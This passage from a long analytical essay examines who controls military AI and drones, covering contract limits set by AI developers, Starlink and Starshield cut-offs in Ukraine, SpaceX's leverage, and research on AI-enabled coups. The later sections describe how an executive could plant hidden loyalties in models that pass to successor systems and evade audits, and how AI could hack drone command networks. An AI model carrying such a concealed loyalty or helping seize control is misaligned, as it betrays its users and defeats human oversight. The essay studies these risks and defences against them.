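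Critics also distrust the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, a former Pentagon official who worked on military AI called "intentional" a "get out of jail free card". If an analyst searched everyone's location data for foreign agents at a protest, the department could say it was looking for foreigners and caught the Americans only incidentally. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would even count building dossiers on citizens from purchased data as "surveillance". Carson has an interest here, since Anthropic partly funds the political group he co-founded, but his reading is plausible, and the published text does not define "surveillance".

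Anthropic's terms are also vague in places. "Mass" has no obvious threshold, and Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence, so it might have had the same argument about the protest. But Anthropic's limits could forbid something lawful, whereas OpenAI's weapons clause, and perhaps its surveillance clause, forbids only what another rule already forbids.

OpenAI relies more on technical controls. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and monitoring around the model. It also serves the model only from the cloud, and its cleared staff work alongside the government's. The Pentagon may therefore have accepted more day-to-day control by OpenAI than Anthropic had sought through its two prohibitions. A commander can read a written ban before planning an operation, but an update to OpenAI's filters could block a request that worked the day before.

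These contracts are closely tied to drones. Bloomberg Government reports that OpenAI joined a team in a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, where its models would turn spoken commands into digital instructions. OpenAI said this complied with its usage policy. A human gives the order, so the model arguably isn't directing the weapons independently, but a mistranslated order could still send them to the wrong place.

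### Unelected executives

One objection to developer limits is that company executives, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, are not elected. *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026) reports that the America First Policy Institute told the appeals court that AI companies should not be able to "dictate the terms of war".

The best reply is that a seller can refuse a sale without commanding anything. An army that dislikes a drone maker's terms can buy another drone, build its own or do without. A group of former judges, appointed by presidents of both parties, wrote in a brief quoted by KVIA that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic". Amodei also acknowledged the department's right to choose other contractors and offered to help it switch. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* adds that citizens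 owe the military what the law requires, but have no further duty to act against their conscience.

This reply works for limits that both sides agree on before the sale, but not for a supplier that cuts off service in the middle of a war. Patel admires Anthropic's stand but would probably have rejected its terms if he were defense secretary. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to end a Starlink contract if Musk decides that a war lacks authorization from Congress. No military could safely depend on a network that one man might switch off, even under a condition that sounds reasonable. The reply also depends on there being other sellers. Patel concedes that it would be unacceptable for a private company to be the only entity able to build robot armies.

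Many of Anthropic's supporters in court were defending its right to refuse, not necessarily the limits it set. Newsday reported that Microsoft and 22 former high-ranking military officials, including former secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, asked a judge to block the supply chain risk designation. Irpan, who signed the employees' brief, holds roughly the view that the Pentagon was right to end the deal but wrong to impose that penalty. He quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who drafted much of Trump's AI Action Plan, as writing that the rational response was "to cancel Anthropic's contract" and publicly reject such limits.

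### Limits that grow

A supplier that sets two prohibitions this year could set ten next year. OpenAI already lists a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. Amodei answers that Anthropic has never objected to a particular military operation or tried to restrict its technology case by case. Contract law also offers some protection, because a supplier normally can't add a term to a signed contract without the buyer's consent. But it can ask for more restrictions at renewal, when an army that has trained thousands of people on the product is in a weak position to refuse.

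Developers can also loosen their limits. OpenAI once prohibited all military use, but dropped that rule in 2024. Anyone who hopes that supplier limits will restrain a future government should worry about this at least as much, since developers can make a lot of money by removing them.

Some critics see hypocrisy in a company that asks for regulation and then resists the government. In his later essay, Amodei wants officials to have the power to block dangerous AI models. The podcast host Wiblin replies that how and why a government gets involved matters, so a person can consistently favour safety tests and oppose forced surveillance work. Patel is less comfortable with the combination because he fears that officials would use vague safety rules to ban any model trained to refuse their requests, on the ground that its refusals made it an "autonomy risk".

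### Rivals who will supply it

The Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI within hours of blacklisting Anthropic, and it had also made a deal with Musk's xAI. Patel thinks the problem will get worse. Even if the three leading developers all refused, he expects that others would match today's best models within about 12 months and that some vendor would then be willing to help with surveillance.

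Developers could respond by refusing together. Nearly 50 OpenAI employees and 175 at Google signed an open letter urging their leaders to "stand together" against the Pentagon's demands, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. OpenAI's agreement shows how hard it is to refuse together when the first company to accept gets the contract. Patel still values Anthropic's refusal because it helps set a norm, but he thinks only laws and shared political norms can keep limits in place in the long run.

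One company's refusal would probably achieve even less with ordinary drone software, because there are many drone makers and basic navigation modules are cheap. A ministry that wanted such a drone to act without an operator's approval would need only one willing supplier or a few competent programmers of its own.

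## The case that companies could come to outweigh governments

Some writers think power will gradually move from governments to companies that supply something an army needs and can't get elsewhere. A ministry that has a dispute with the maker of a $50 navigation module can probably buy one from another firm within weeks, but it can't replace a network of thousands of satellites that way. In these writers' view, the network's owner can influence a war without ordering an attack, by raising its price or declining to extend its service to a new area. A government that expects this will start to plan around the firm's wishes.

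Amodei and his supporters regard a supplier's refusal as a safeguard. The writers who worry about supply describe much the same power but mostly find it alarming, because a company can use it to block justified attacks as well as reckless ones.

### How supply turns into influence

*Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by a Harvard study group for the university's Belfer Center, makes the mildest version of the argument, that AI has given technology companies "a seat at the high table". Governments rely on private firms for chips, the leading models and the expertise to use them, so national security comes to depend on those firms' ethical standards and business decisions. The paper cites Detachment 201, a US Army unit for executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, as evidence of the firms' standing. This is a weak example, because people who join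 an army normally take orders from it. The paper is also mainly about general-purpose models, and influence with governments is far short of control over a drone force.

John Severini, a doctoral student in government at Georgetown University, goes much further in *War by Other Means* (2026), an essay for Palladium Magazine. Like Amodei, he starts from the fact that rulers need willing soldiers. He argues that if machines do the fighting, the firms that build and maintain them gain the bargaining power that soldiers used to have. He opens with an assault near Lyptsi in December 2024, in which a Ukrainian brigade took Russian positions with drones and ground robots and had no soldiers on the battlefield. However, soldiers piloted the machines from elsewhere, so the brigade still needed their cooperation.

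Severini thinks that governments grow more dependent on their software suppliers each year. His example is Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew from a $70 million contract, with $9 million for Google, into a $1.5 billion programme, with nearly $800 million for Palantir. As officers build their routines around such a system, only the maker's engineers know how to change or even audit it. Taking back control then costs more than it would have at the start.

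Severini calls nationalisation an illusory answer to a government's dependence on a defence technology firm, because such a firm is valuable mainly for its ability to keep inventing. He asks how many of Anthropic's staff would stay if Washington seized the company, rather than leave for another laboratory.

This is a good argument about a model developer, whose product can fall behind within months, but it is weaker for a satellite network. The satellites would still be in orbit right after a seizure, and the loss of engineers would matter more as the satellites wore out over the following years. Governments also seldom need to own a firm to influence it, since they can threaten its contracts and licences. Severini concedes that companies do not yet coordinate with each other when they disagree with the state, and OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon supports this.

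Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, mostly argues that AI favours major powers, though he also writes that military power is spreading "across many countries and even private companies", which resembles Severini's view. He expects data centres full of military AI to direct enormous drone forces, and large countries to win that contest much as a few giants took over the early internet. He thinks companies weaken governments mainly through politics, for example by undermining export controls on China. Ferguson is a technology investor and discloses holdings in Nvidia and Microsoft, so he is criticising an industry from which he profits. He does not ask who would own the data centres. In the United States, private companies own most of the large ones, so his forecast could come true and still leave the Pentagon dependent on a few suppliers.

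### Two companies that had armies

Companies have held far more military power than any technology firm does now. The English East India Company, which Elizabeth I chartered in 1600 to trade with Asia, became a territorial power after its victory at Plassey in Bengal in 1757. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. By the early 1800s it had around 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

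The company thus controlled its own men and, through the taxes, much of the money that paid them. But its legal existence depended on a charter that Parliament could amend, and its ships depended on the Royal Navy for protection in wartime. It also borrowed heavily, and when it nearly went bankrupt in 1772, Parliament lent it £1.4 million and began to regulate its rule in Bengal. An act of 1784 put its political decisions under a government board. It lost its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and had to stop trading altogether after 1833. Much of its Bengal army rebelled in 1857, British government troops helped put down the rebellion, and in August 1858 Parliament transferred the company's territories and armies to the Crown. Some of its European soldiers protested and about 10,000 took a discharge, but the company did not use force to save itself.

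The British state took over the East India Company easily in the end, but only 85 years after the first act regulating it. In the meantime the company defeated, deposed or subordinated a long series of Indian rulers. The British government's power over the company was of little use to those rulers, because they had no votes in Parliament and no control over the company's charter.

Russia settled its dispute with the Wagner Group, a mercenary company, much faster. American officials estimated that Wagner had about 50,000 fighters in Ukraine at the start of 2023, some 40,000 of them convicts. Its owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, commanded their loyalty, but the state provided nearly everything else. President Vladimir Putin later said Russia had paid Wagner about 86 billion roubles, roughly $1 billion, in the year to May 2023. Prigozhin spent that spring publicly accusing the defence ministry of withholding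 ammunition. In June the ministry ordered volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended his independence.

Prigozhin mutinied on 23 June. His men occupied the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, shot down several Russian aircraft and drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow. Few Russian soldiers tried to stop them, but no large army unit joined them. He called off the march the next day under a deal that the president of Belarus brokered. By mid-July Wagner had handed over more than 2,000 pieces of military equipment. Prigozhin died in a plane crash on 23 August.

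Wagner could threaten the Russian government for a day because its armed men were already near the capital, but it could not have kept fighting for long without the state's money and shells. SpaceX has no soldiers, but soldiers depend on its network. It still needs a government, since US agencies license its launches and radio frequencies. If history is any guide, a company can defy its own state only for as long as it can do without what that state provides, and a foreign state that provides the company with nothing is much less protected from it.

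### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is the best modern evidence for corporate power over a drone force, though it is a communications link and so shows little about AI models or autonomy software. Two days after Russia's invasion in February 2022, Fedorov, then a deputy prime minister, asked Musk for the service, and Musk announced ten hours later that it was active. Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals by April 2025. Kuragina (2026) reports in *Tethered to Starlink* that SpaceX's satellites have since let Ukrainian drones hit moving objects dozens or even hundreds of kilometres behind the front.

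Musk's best-known decision concerned Crimea. On the night of 16 September 2022, sea drones that Ukraine had sent towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol lost their Starlink connection. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk said he had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because activating it would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023). Isaacson then accepted that Ukraine had wrongly believed that coverage was on. But participants in the attack told the news site Ukrainska Pravda that the link had stopped abruptly 70 kilometres from the target, according to Euromaidan Press' *UP*.

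The participants' account does not settle the dispute, because a boat crossing the edge of a coverage area loses its signal abruptly whether engineers set that edge the same evening or months earlier. Neither Musk nor Isaacson disputes that Ukraine wanted coverage off Crimea and that Musk decided against it. An unelected businessman therefore helped decide whether the attack could work.

Switching off a service that soldiers already use is more serious than declining to extend it. According to a Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal (2025), Musk ordered such a shutoff about two weeks later, during Ukraine's offensive in the Kherson region. Three people familiar with the order said that he told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones went dark and artillery units struggled to aim.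 A Ukrainian military official blamed the outage for a failed attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav. Ukraine later took both the town and the city of Kherson.

The outage is well established. Taras Tymochko, a Ukrainian signals specialist in the region, said it lasted several hours, and Maryna Tsirkun, a drone expert, said hers lasted several days. It is less certain that Musk ordered it, because that claim comes from three unnamed people. SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" without identifying an error, and Musk had written a few months earlier that "we would never do such a thing".

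The report is probably right, partly because SpaceX has admitted to something similar. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink for offence and had acted to prevent it. But Musk's motive is unclear. The three people thought he feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke a Russian nuclear attack. Biden administration officials had told him privately that they were worried too. Reuters could not establish whether anyone from the White House or the Pentagon discussed the shutdown with him afterwards.

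In February 2026 SpaceX used the same power against Russia. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), Russian troops had obtained terminals through third countries and registered them to front men, and by the end of 2025 they were mounting them on strike drones that could reach 80 kilometres behind Ukrainian lines. SpaceX first disconnected any terminal moving faster than about 75 to 90 kilometres an hour, just below the drones' cruising speed. Fedorov's ministry then drew up a "white list" of Ukrainian terminals, and SpaceX disconnected the rest on 5 February.

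Both sides agree that the Starlink cut-off hurt the Russian army. An adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry called it a disaster for Russian command, and a Russian politician wrote of "a hellish mess", according to TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions*. The extent of the harm is harder to judge. Ukrainian officials claimed that Russian assaults had stopped in many places, but the report on the cut-off by OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, also recorded Russian advances near Kostiantynivka. SpaceX also disconnected some Ukrainian units that had not yet registered.

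SpaceX disrupted the Russian army's communications within days, and Russia, a nuclear-armed state, had no quick remedy. But SpaceX acted together with the Ukrainian government, which chose who stayed connected to Starlink. Russia had never licensed Starlink and had no contract with SpaceX to enforce, so its army had built part of its command system on a service it had no right to use.

### The October 2026 restrictions

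By 2026 Ukraine's drones relied partly on Starshield, a military version of Starlink that SpaceX sells mainly to the Pentagon. On the night of 13 October, Starshield terminals in Ukraine began to lose their connection at high speed. The cut-off was about 160 kilometres an hour at first, fell to 60–80 the next day and then rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). Troops had to cancel missions, and the disconnections hampered long-range strikes and the drones that intercept Russian Shaheds, which are cheap long-range attack drones. On 24 October the defence ministry reported stable connections above 400 kilometres an hour, according to Axios's *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (Ravid, 2026).

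Nobody has established publicly who ordered the restrictions on Starshield for Ukraine. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House and reached the Pentagon as a message that the service needed to be slowed (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, The Straits Times, 2026). A senior Ukrainian official said Kyiv had heard the same from Washington. Musk wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield, so the military or the president decides its limits. At the time, Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop bombing Russian oil refineries, and Zelenskyy saw the restrictions as retaliation.

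But a senior US official denied that Trump had made any such request, and the White House called the problem a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). Hegseth also denied giving an order. On 20 October, CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* cited people who said Musk himself had made the decision.

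A malfunction is the least likely explanation, because a fault would not normally make a speed limit rise and fall for days. Choosing between the White House and Musk is harder, because each had a reason to blame the other and the witnesses on both sides are anonymous.

If the White House gave the order, the episode is evidence against Severini, because a government used a company and the company complied within hours. If Musk acted alone, he restricted a system that he describes as government property, which would be a stronger example of corporate power than anything he did in 2022. The result was the same for a Ukrainian drone crew in either case, because their own government had not agreed to the limit and could not remove it.

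### When the customer is the Pentagon

A price dispute is the clearest evidence that SpaceX has leverage over its own government. In early 2026 the United States was bombing Iran with LUCAS drones, one-way attack aircraft that cost about $30,000 each and can use Starlink for guidance. Within weeks of the first strikes, SpaceX executives told the Pentagon that it was paying about $5,000 per terminal for a service worth closer to $25,000, according to Dawn's *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war* (2026). SpaceX wanted to charge its aircraft rate, but Pentagon officials objected that this was a monthly fee and that a one-way drone needs the connection for only minutes or hours.

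Air Force Times' *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war* reports that the Pentagon paid SpaceX's higher price for Starlink drone connections, which almost doubled the cost of each drone. Musk and Pentagon spokespeople disputed parts of this account, according to *Pentagon Agrees to SpaceX Starlink Price Hike for Drone Connections* on the news aggregator Particle.news.

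At those prices, connecting a thousand drones would cost an extra $20 million. The Pentagon can easily afford that, but it had no comparable network to switch to mid-campaign. SpaceX used its advantage to earn more money, and no one has reported that it tried to influence what the drones attacked. That is much less power than Severini predicts, though a supplier that can raise its price during a war could in principle ask for something other than money.

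SpaceX also has a lot to lose, with about $22 billion in federal contracts in 2025. When Musk and Trump quarrelled that year, Trump threatened to end contracts with Musk's companies, and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. Musk soon withdrew his threat, but NASA's lawyers had already begun to examine whether it counted as notice to end the contract. The quarrel suggests that each side could hurt the other badly and that neither could leave quickly. This falls short of a company outweighing a government, but it gives SpaceX more leverage than an ordinary military supplier has.

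### Why smaller states are more exposed

Few countries can train a leading AI model or launch a satellite network. Mishra and colleagues point out that smaller states can now license foreign models for military use, because large developers have dropped their bans on it. A licence is much cheaper than a national model, but it gives the buyer little of the leverage that Washington has over SpaceX.

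Suppose a country of five million people buys 3,000 American drones and licenses an American AI model to plan their missions. If either supplier suspends its service, the country's parliament can't compel an American company to resume it, and a lawsuit would take years. The country's business may also be too small to matter to the supplier. By mid-2025 Poland had paid around $89 million for about half of Ukraine's Starlink terminals and the subscriptions for them. That is less than 1 percent of the revenue that the consulting firm Novaspace expected Starlink to earn in 2025 alone.

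The supplier's own government, however, can force it to comply. Washington can refuse an export licence, and the Pentagon holds the contract that provides much of Ukraine's satellite service. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the state's security agencies on request, and Mishra and colleagues infer that Beijing sees its AI exports as a source of geopolitical leverage. A small state that thinks it has bought from a company may therefore have given a foreign government leverage over its army.

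A government may not know whom to ask for help. In October 2026 Ukrainian officials phoned the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon while Zelenskyy publicly appealed to Musk, calling the slowdown a "big mistake".

Ukraine had some leverage. American politicians of both parties criticised the restrictions, and Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, announced an inquiry into the Pentagon's role. The service came back within two weeks. A country with fewer supporters in Congress or a less popular war could hardly expect the same.

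Other governments had reached the same conclusion before October. A person familiar with the views of Italy's president, Sergio Mattarella, told Reuters in 2025 that Italy needed assurances "that we can't be shut down". Taiwan, worried about Musk's business interests in China, is developing its own satellites. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, argued for duplicate systems in wartime, even at a high cost. A second American network would protect Poland from a decision by Musk, but protection from a decision by the US president would probably require a network from another country.

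Domestic drone factories don't solve this problem either. Ukraine makes millions of airframes a year, but the October restrictions still grounded some of its missions because they relied on a foreign satellite link.

### Several parts from one company

A firm that supplies several parts of a drone force would be harder to replace than one that supplies only one. SpaceX may become such a firm. In early 2026 it acquired xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models. On 16 February, Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported that both companies had entered the $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, in which OpenAI was helping another team.

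The report relies on unnamed sources. Reuters wrote in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* that it could not verify the story, and neither the companies nor the Pentagon's innovation unit immediately answered its questions. Bloomberg's reporting on the contest has been detailed, so SpaceX probably did enter, but its entry doesn't show that it will win or deliver a working swarm.

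The contest is also for software, which competitors had six months to build, according to DroneXL (2026). If SpaceX won, it would own the satellite link, a general-purpose AI model and the swarm software, while other firms could still make the easily replaced airframes.

Other AI companies were more cautious about the same contest. Two people told Bloomberg that OpenAI's models would have no role in operating the swarm or choosing targets (*OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial*, 2026). Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, although its proposal had been successful. Such caution may help concentrate the market by leaving fewer rivals to a company willing to supply everything.

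Common ownership would let a company use one product to protect another. If the Pentagon wanted to replace Grok with a rival's model, SpaceX could charge more for the satellite link, as it did during the Iran war for a different reason. The Pentagon could write contracts that forbid this, and it is already trying to spread its purchases among more suppliers. It could also threaten all of SpaceX's contracts at once, so common ownership would give the government more leverage too. An allied army that rented the link, the model and the swarm software from SpaceX could not make that threat, and a single decision by Musk or Washington could cut off all three on the same day.

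## The case that the danger is a small group on either side

Only a few people had to agree to slow Ukraine's Starshield terminals in October 2026, whether the decision came from the White House or Elon Musk. Some researchers think the number of people who must agree matters more than whether they work for a government or a company. If a handful of people can direct a drone force without anyone else's cooperation, they could use it against their own country.

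Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI systems instead of human supporters. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt one, and that it could succeed even in an established democracy. Their argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. The drones flying in Ukraine are far less capable, so the report is mostly a forecast.

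### Why coups have needed many people

In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive ones. In a military coup, officers send troops to occupy important buildings and announce that the government has fallen. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state gradually strips the courts and the legislature of their power to stop him. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades.

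Both kinds of coup depend on other people. The officers need troops, and the president needs officials and police who will carry out his orders. Even after a successful coup, the new rulers need the rest of society to keep working. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so many people were unhappy with how it ran the country.

Most of the army doesn't have to help, though, as long as it stays out of the way. Davidson relies here on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that soldiers want to avoid killing each other and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince every unit that the others have already accepted the coup, which is why they capture radio stations. Some call the top commanders to a meeting, announce that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see if anybody objects. Davidson thinks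 a tenth of an army can win this way even if most soldiers prefer the old government, because it is dangerous for them to ask each other what they prefer.

Forethought's report says that 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'ba of Gabon in 1963, that 60 deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and that only 10 carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. The Gabonese coup was actually in February 1964, and French troops restored M'ba to office within about two days, so 150 soldiers were enough only until a stronger force intervened. None of the three countries was an established democracy. Military coups are rare in established democracies, which the report attributes to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

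Machines could remove the need for all this cooperation. Davidson thinks troops would give very little help to a US president who attempted a coup today, but that under current law it might be "completely legal" to program military robots to obey him. The army would not have to consist entirely of robots, and he suggests that plotters could succeed if 10 percent of the machines were secretly loyal to them and the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

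### Whom the machines obey

If soldiers' consent no longer limits what a leader can do, the important question is which individuals the machines obey. Forethought describes three dangers: machines openly loyal to an institution's leader, machines with a hidden loyalty, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable AI.

Open loyalty would favour a head of state most. A president who commands the armed forces can argue, with some justification, that their weapons must follow his orders. In one of the report's scenarios, officials rushing to match a rival power train military robots to obey both the law and the president, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. A general could benefit in the same way if all the drones answered to one headquarters. The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command would put a single four-star officer in charge. That is much less worrying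 as long as the officer needs hundreds of people to fly the drones.

No army would knowingly buy drones that obey their manufacturer's chief executive, so open loyalty is less useful to companies. But an executive could staff his company with AI systems that obey only him, and have them do work that human engineers would refuse or report.

He could use those systems to create a hidden loyalty, which is an AI system's concealed tendency to serve someone other than its apparent user. In the report's account, the chief executive replaces his engineers with obedient AI and orders it to make the company's next model secretly loyal to him. That model passes the loyalty on to the models it helps build, which defence contractors then use to design military systems. An army might test its new drones carefully and find nothing wrong, because the tampering happened years earlier at a company it had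 no contract with.

A government official, a senior employee or a foreign spy could also plant a hidden loyalty in a model, but a general would probably need help from someone at the company. In 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to plant one in a prominent model unnoticed, because it would take a lot of technical work. The danger grows as AI takes over more of that work and fewer employees see how the company trains its models.

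A cheap guidance module is too simple to have a loyalty in this sense, but a programmer could still hide a backdoor in it. The backdoor might make the drone ignore certain vehicles or accept commands from somebody else. This kind of backdoor requires no advanced AI, and careful buyers already check for it.

A small group could gain an advantage through exclusive access to AI that is much better than its opponents' at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons, even if the drones themselves are not disloyal. A chief executive could delay a model's release and use it himself, while a president or a general could demand sole access on national security grounds. The report also considers a company that secretly builds its own army. This is hard to imagine while a company needs factory workers and explosives suppliers, but the report assumes that AI can do most physical labour by then.

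Of the three, open loyalty is the most realistic danger for drone forces in the next few years, because it requires no technical breakthrough and no secrecy.

The report's longest scenario features Nathan Reeves, the fictional head of a US government AI project. He has his AI systems design drones and tanks that are secretly loyal to him, and surrounds the White House with robots when the president tries to escalate a conflict. Government ownership makes his coup easier, because the government has put all its most advanced AI under one man. Forethought opposes centralising AI development in this way unless it is needed to reduce other risks. The CSIS proposal for military ownership of drone coordination software has a similar problem, because the officials who control that software would need close supervision.

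### Seizing drones by hacking

People with no authority over a drone force might still take control of it by hacking its computers. Forethought describes an attacker who disables some of an army's machines and uses the rest. This is easier if most of the machines share the same software, since one flaw could then expose them all. In April 2025 Forethought judged that military systems were not yet autonomous or numerous enough for hacking to enable a coup. That is probably still true, but AI has become much better at hacking since then.

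The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, without human help. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, broke in on all 11 runs that finished, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 worth of computing.

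The test was easier than a real attack in important ways. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had also turned off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the models for hacking. The results are therefore good evidence that these models can break into a well-built office network that nobody is defending, but much weaker evidence that they could break into a military network with a team defending it. In another evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier of the two models succeeded on 39 percent of the hard challenges but solved none in the hardest category, "Elite".

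OpenAI nonetheless gave GPT-6.2 Astra its "Critical" rating for cyber capability, and the institute said the results support the rating. According to OpenAI, a model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human intervention.

None of these tests involved a drone, but tests on office networks are still relevant to drone forces because a drone's software and mission orders come from ordinary computers on the ground. Although an outsider can't easily reach a drone that is flying without a radio link, someone who broke into a manufacturer's update server or an army's command software might affect thousands of drones before they took off.

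The safeguards also affect who could attempt this. Members of the public get a model that should refuse to attack a network. A senior person at the company that made the model, or an official with special access, might be able to use a version that doesn't refuse, which is a mild form of the exclusive access that Forethought fears. The low cost also helps defenders, because an army could have such a model attack its own network for a few hundred dollars and then fix whatever it found. The report recommends hardening critical systems in this way before AI weapons are widely deployed.

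### AI that follows the law

One proposed answer to disloyal machines is to make them obey the law above any person. In *Law-Following AI*, the legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI agents, which they define as systems that perform computer tasks as competently as human experts. An agent working for a government would follow its superiors' lawful orders and refuse illegal ones, as a good soldier should. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that governments should verify that agents will obey the law before giving them any official power.

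The agents would have legal duties of their own but not the rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points to some precedent in Spanish law, which already recognises entities that have no legal personality.

Law-following AI has an advantage over a supplier's usage policy because legislators write the law and can change it. Supporters of government command could accept machines that enforce public law more easily than machines that enforce Anthropic's preferences. The law might also restrain company executives, though not completely. Forethought notes that planting a hidden loyalty in an AI system may not be illegal, so AI systems would need a separate rule against helping anyone do it.

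The proposal relies on AI that can interpret ordinary legal language. A general-purpose model that plans missions can do this, but a guidance module can't. In a drone force, the command software would therefore have to run the legal check before sending orders to the drones, and the check wouldn't stop a small group that could bypass that software.

### A disputed order to deploy at home

For a machine to follow the law, the law also has to be clear enough by the time the machine must act. A dispute in 2025 shows how difficult this can be. On 7 June, President Trump took control of part of California's National Guard, against the governor's wishes, and sent it to Los Angeles during protests over immigration raids. On 12 June a federal judge, Charles Breyer, held that Trump had broken the law and ordered him to return control to the governor. An appeals court put that order on hold the same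 evening, before it took effect, and a week later let Trump keep control while the case continued. Breyer ruled on 2 September that the administration had illegally used troops as police, but by then only about 300 of them were left in the city.

If the president had sent law-following drones and they had accepted his own lawyers' opinion, they would have obeyed throughout and been no check on him.

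If the drones followed the courts, they would have obeyed for the first five days because no judge had ruled yet, and after that because the appeals court suspended Breyer's order so quickly. That may well be the right result in a dispute over which judges disagree, but a coup can be over in one night, before any court rules. The drones would also need a trustworthy way to learn what a court had decided, and whoever ran that channel could withhold or forge a ruling.

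If the drones judged the law for themselves, they could refuse illegal orders at once, but their judgement would depend on how their developer had trained them. That would again give unelected executives power over them. Plotters might also use advanced AI to search for legal arguments that persuade the drones, including loopholes that no human officer would take seriously. Training the drones to predict what a panel of judges would say doesn't fully solve this, because a panel that every drone obeyed could stage its own coup.

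Having the machines stand down whenever the law is unclear isn't safe either. Davidson's plotters need only 10 percent of the force if the other 90 percent does nothing. A president facing a revolt by one general might find most of the drones still under his command grounded because it was unclear which side was acting lawfully.

O'Keefe and colleagues call their account only a first step. It would work best against flagrant orders, such as one to fire on a parliament in session, which any competent lawyer would call illegal. For less obvious cases, a cruder rule may be safer. Forethought tentatively suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on citizens at home, and that only human soldiers should deal with a domestic revolt. Amodei has proposed a similar ban on using such weapons inside the United States. A drone could follow such a rule largely by checking its location, without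 interpreting any statute. In Los Angeles, such a rule would have stopped autonomous drones from shooting at protesters, regardless of who had the right to control the Guard, but not from filming them.

### Dividing control

Another answer is to ensure that no single person commands enough machines for a coup, and Forethought suggests two ways to do this. Junior officers could each control a small group of drones, so a general could command the whole force only through them. Alternatively, large operations could require approval from several officials, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful orders.

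If an army gives 100 officers control of 100 drones each, a general who wants 1,000 drones for a coup must win over ten officers. Under a central system, he could command the drones himself. Ten is still a small number, and the Ghanaian coup was reportedly carried out by ten soldiers. Dividing control protects a government mainly if the other 90 officers can find out about the coup and are willing to use their own drones to stop it.

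An army could also buy from several suppliers so that no company could subvert the whole force, but the suppliers would need to develop their software independently as well as have separate owners. If ten drone makers all designed their software with the same AI model, a hidden loyalty in that model might spread to every drone. Forethought therefore wants AI from several developers to design and pilot military systems.

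The report recommends that outside specialists audit models for hidden loyalties, with access to each model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. Researchers have had some success finding hidden aims they planted in test models. But a real plotter would try harder to conceal a hidden loyalty, and might have better AI than the auditors.

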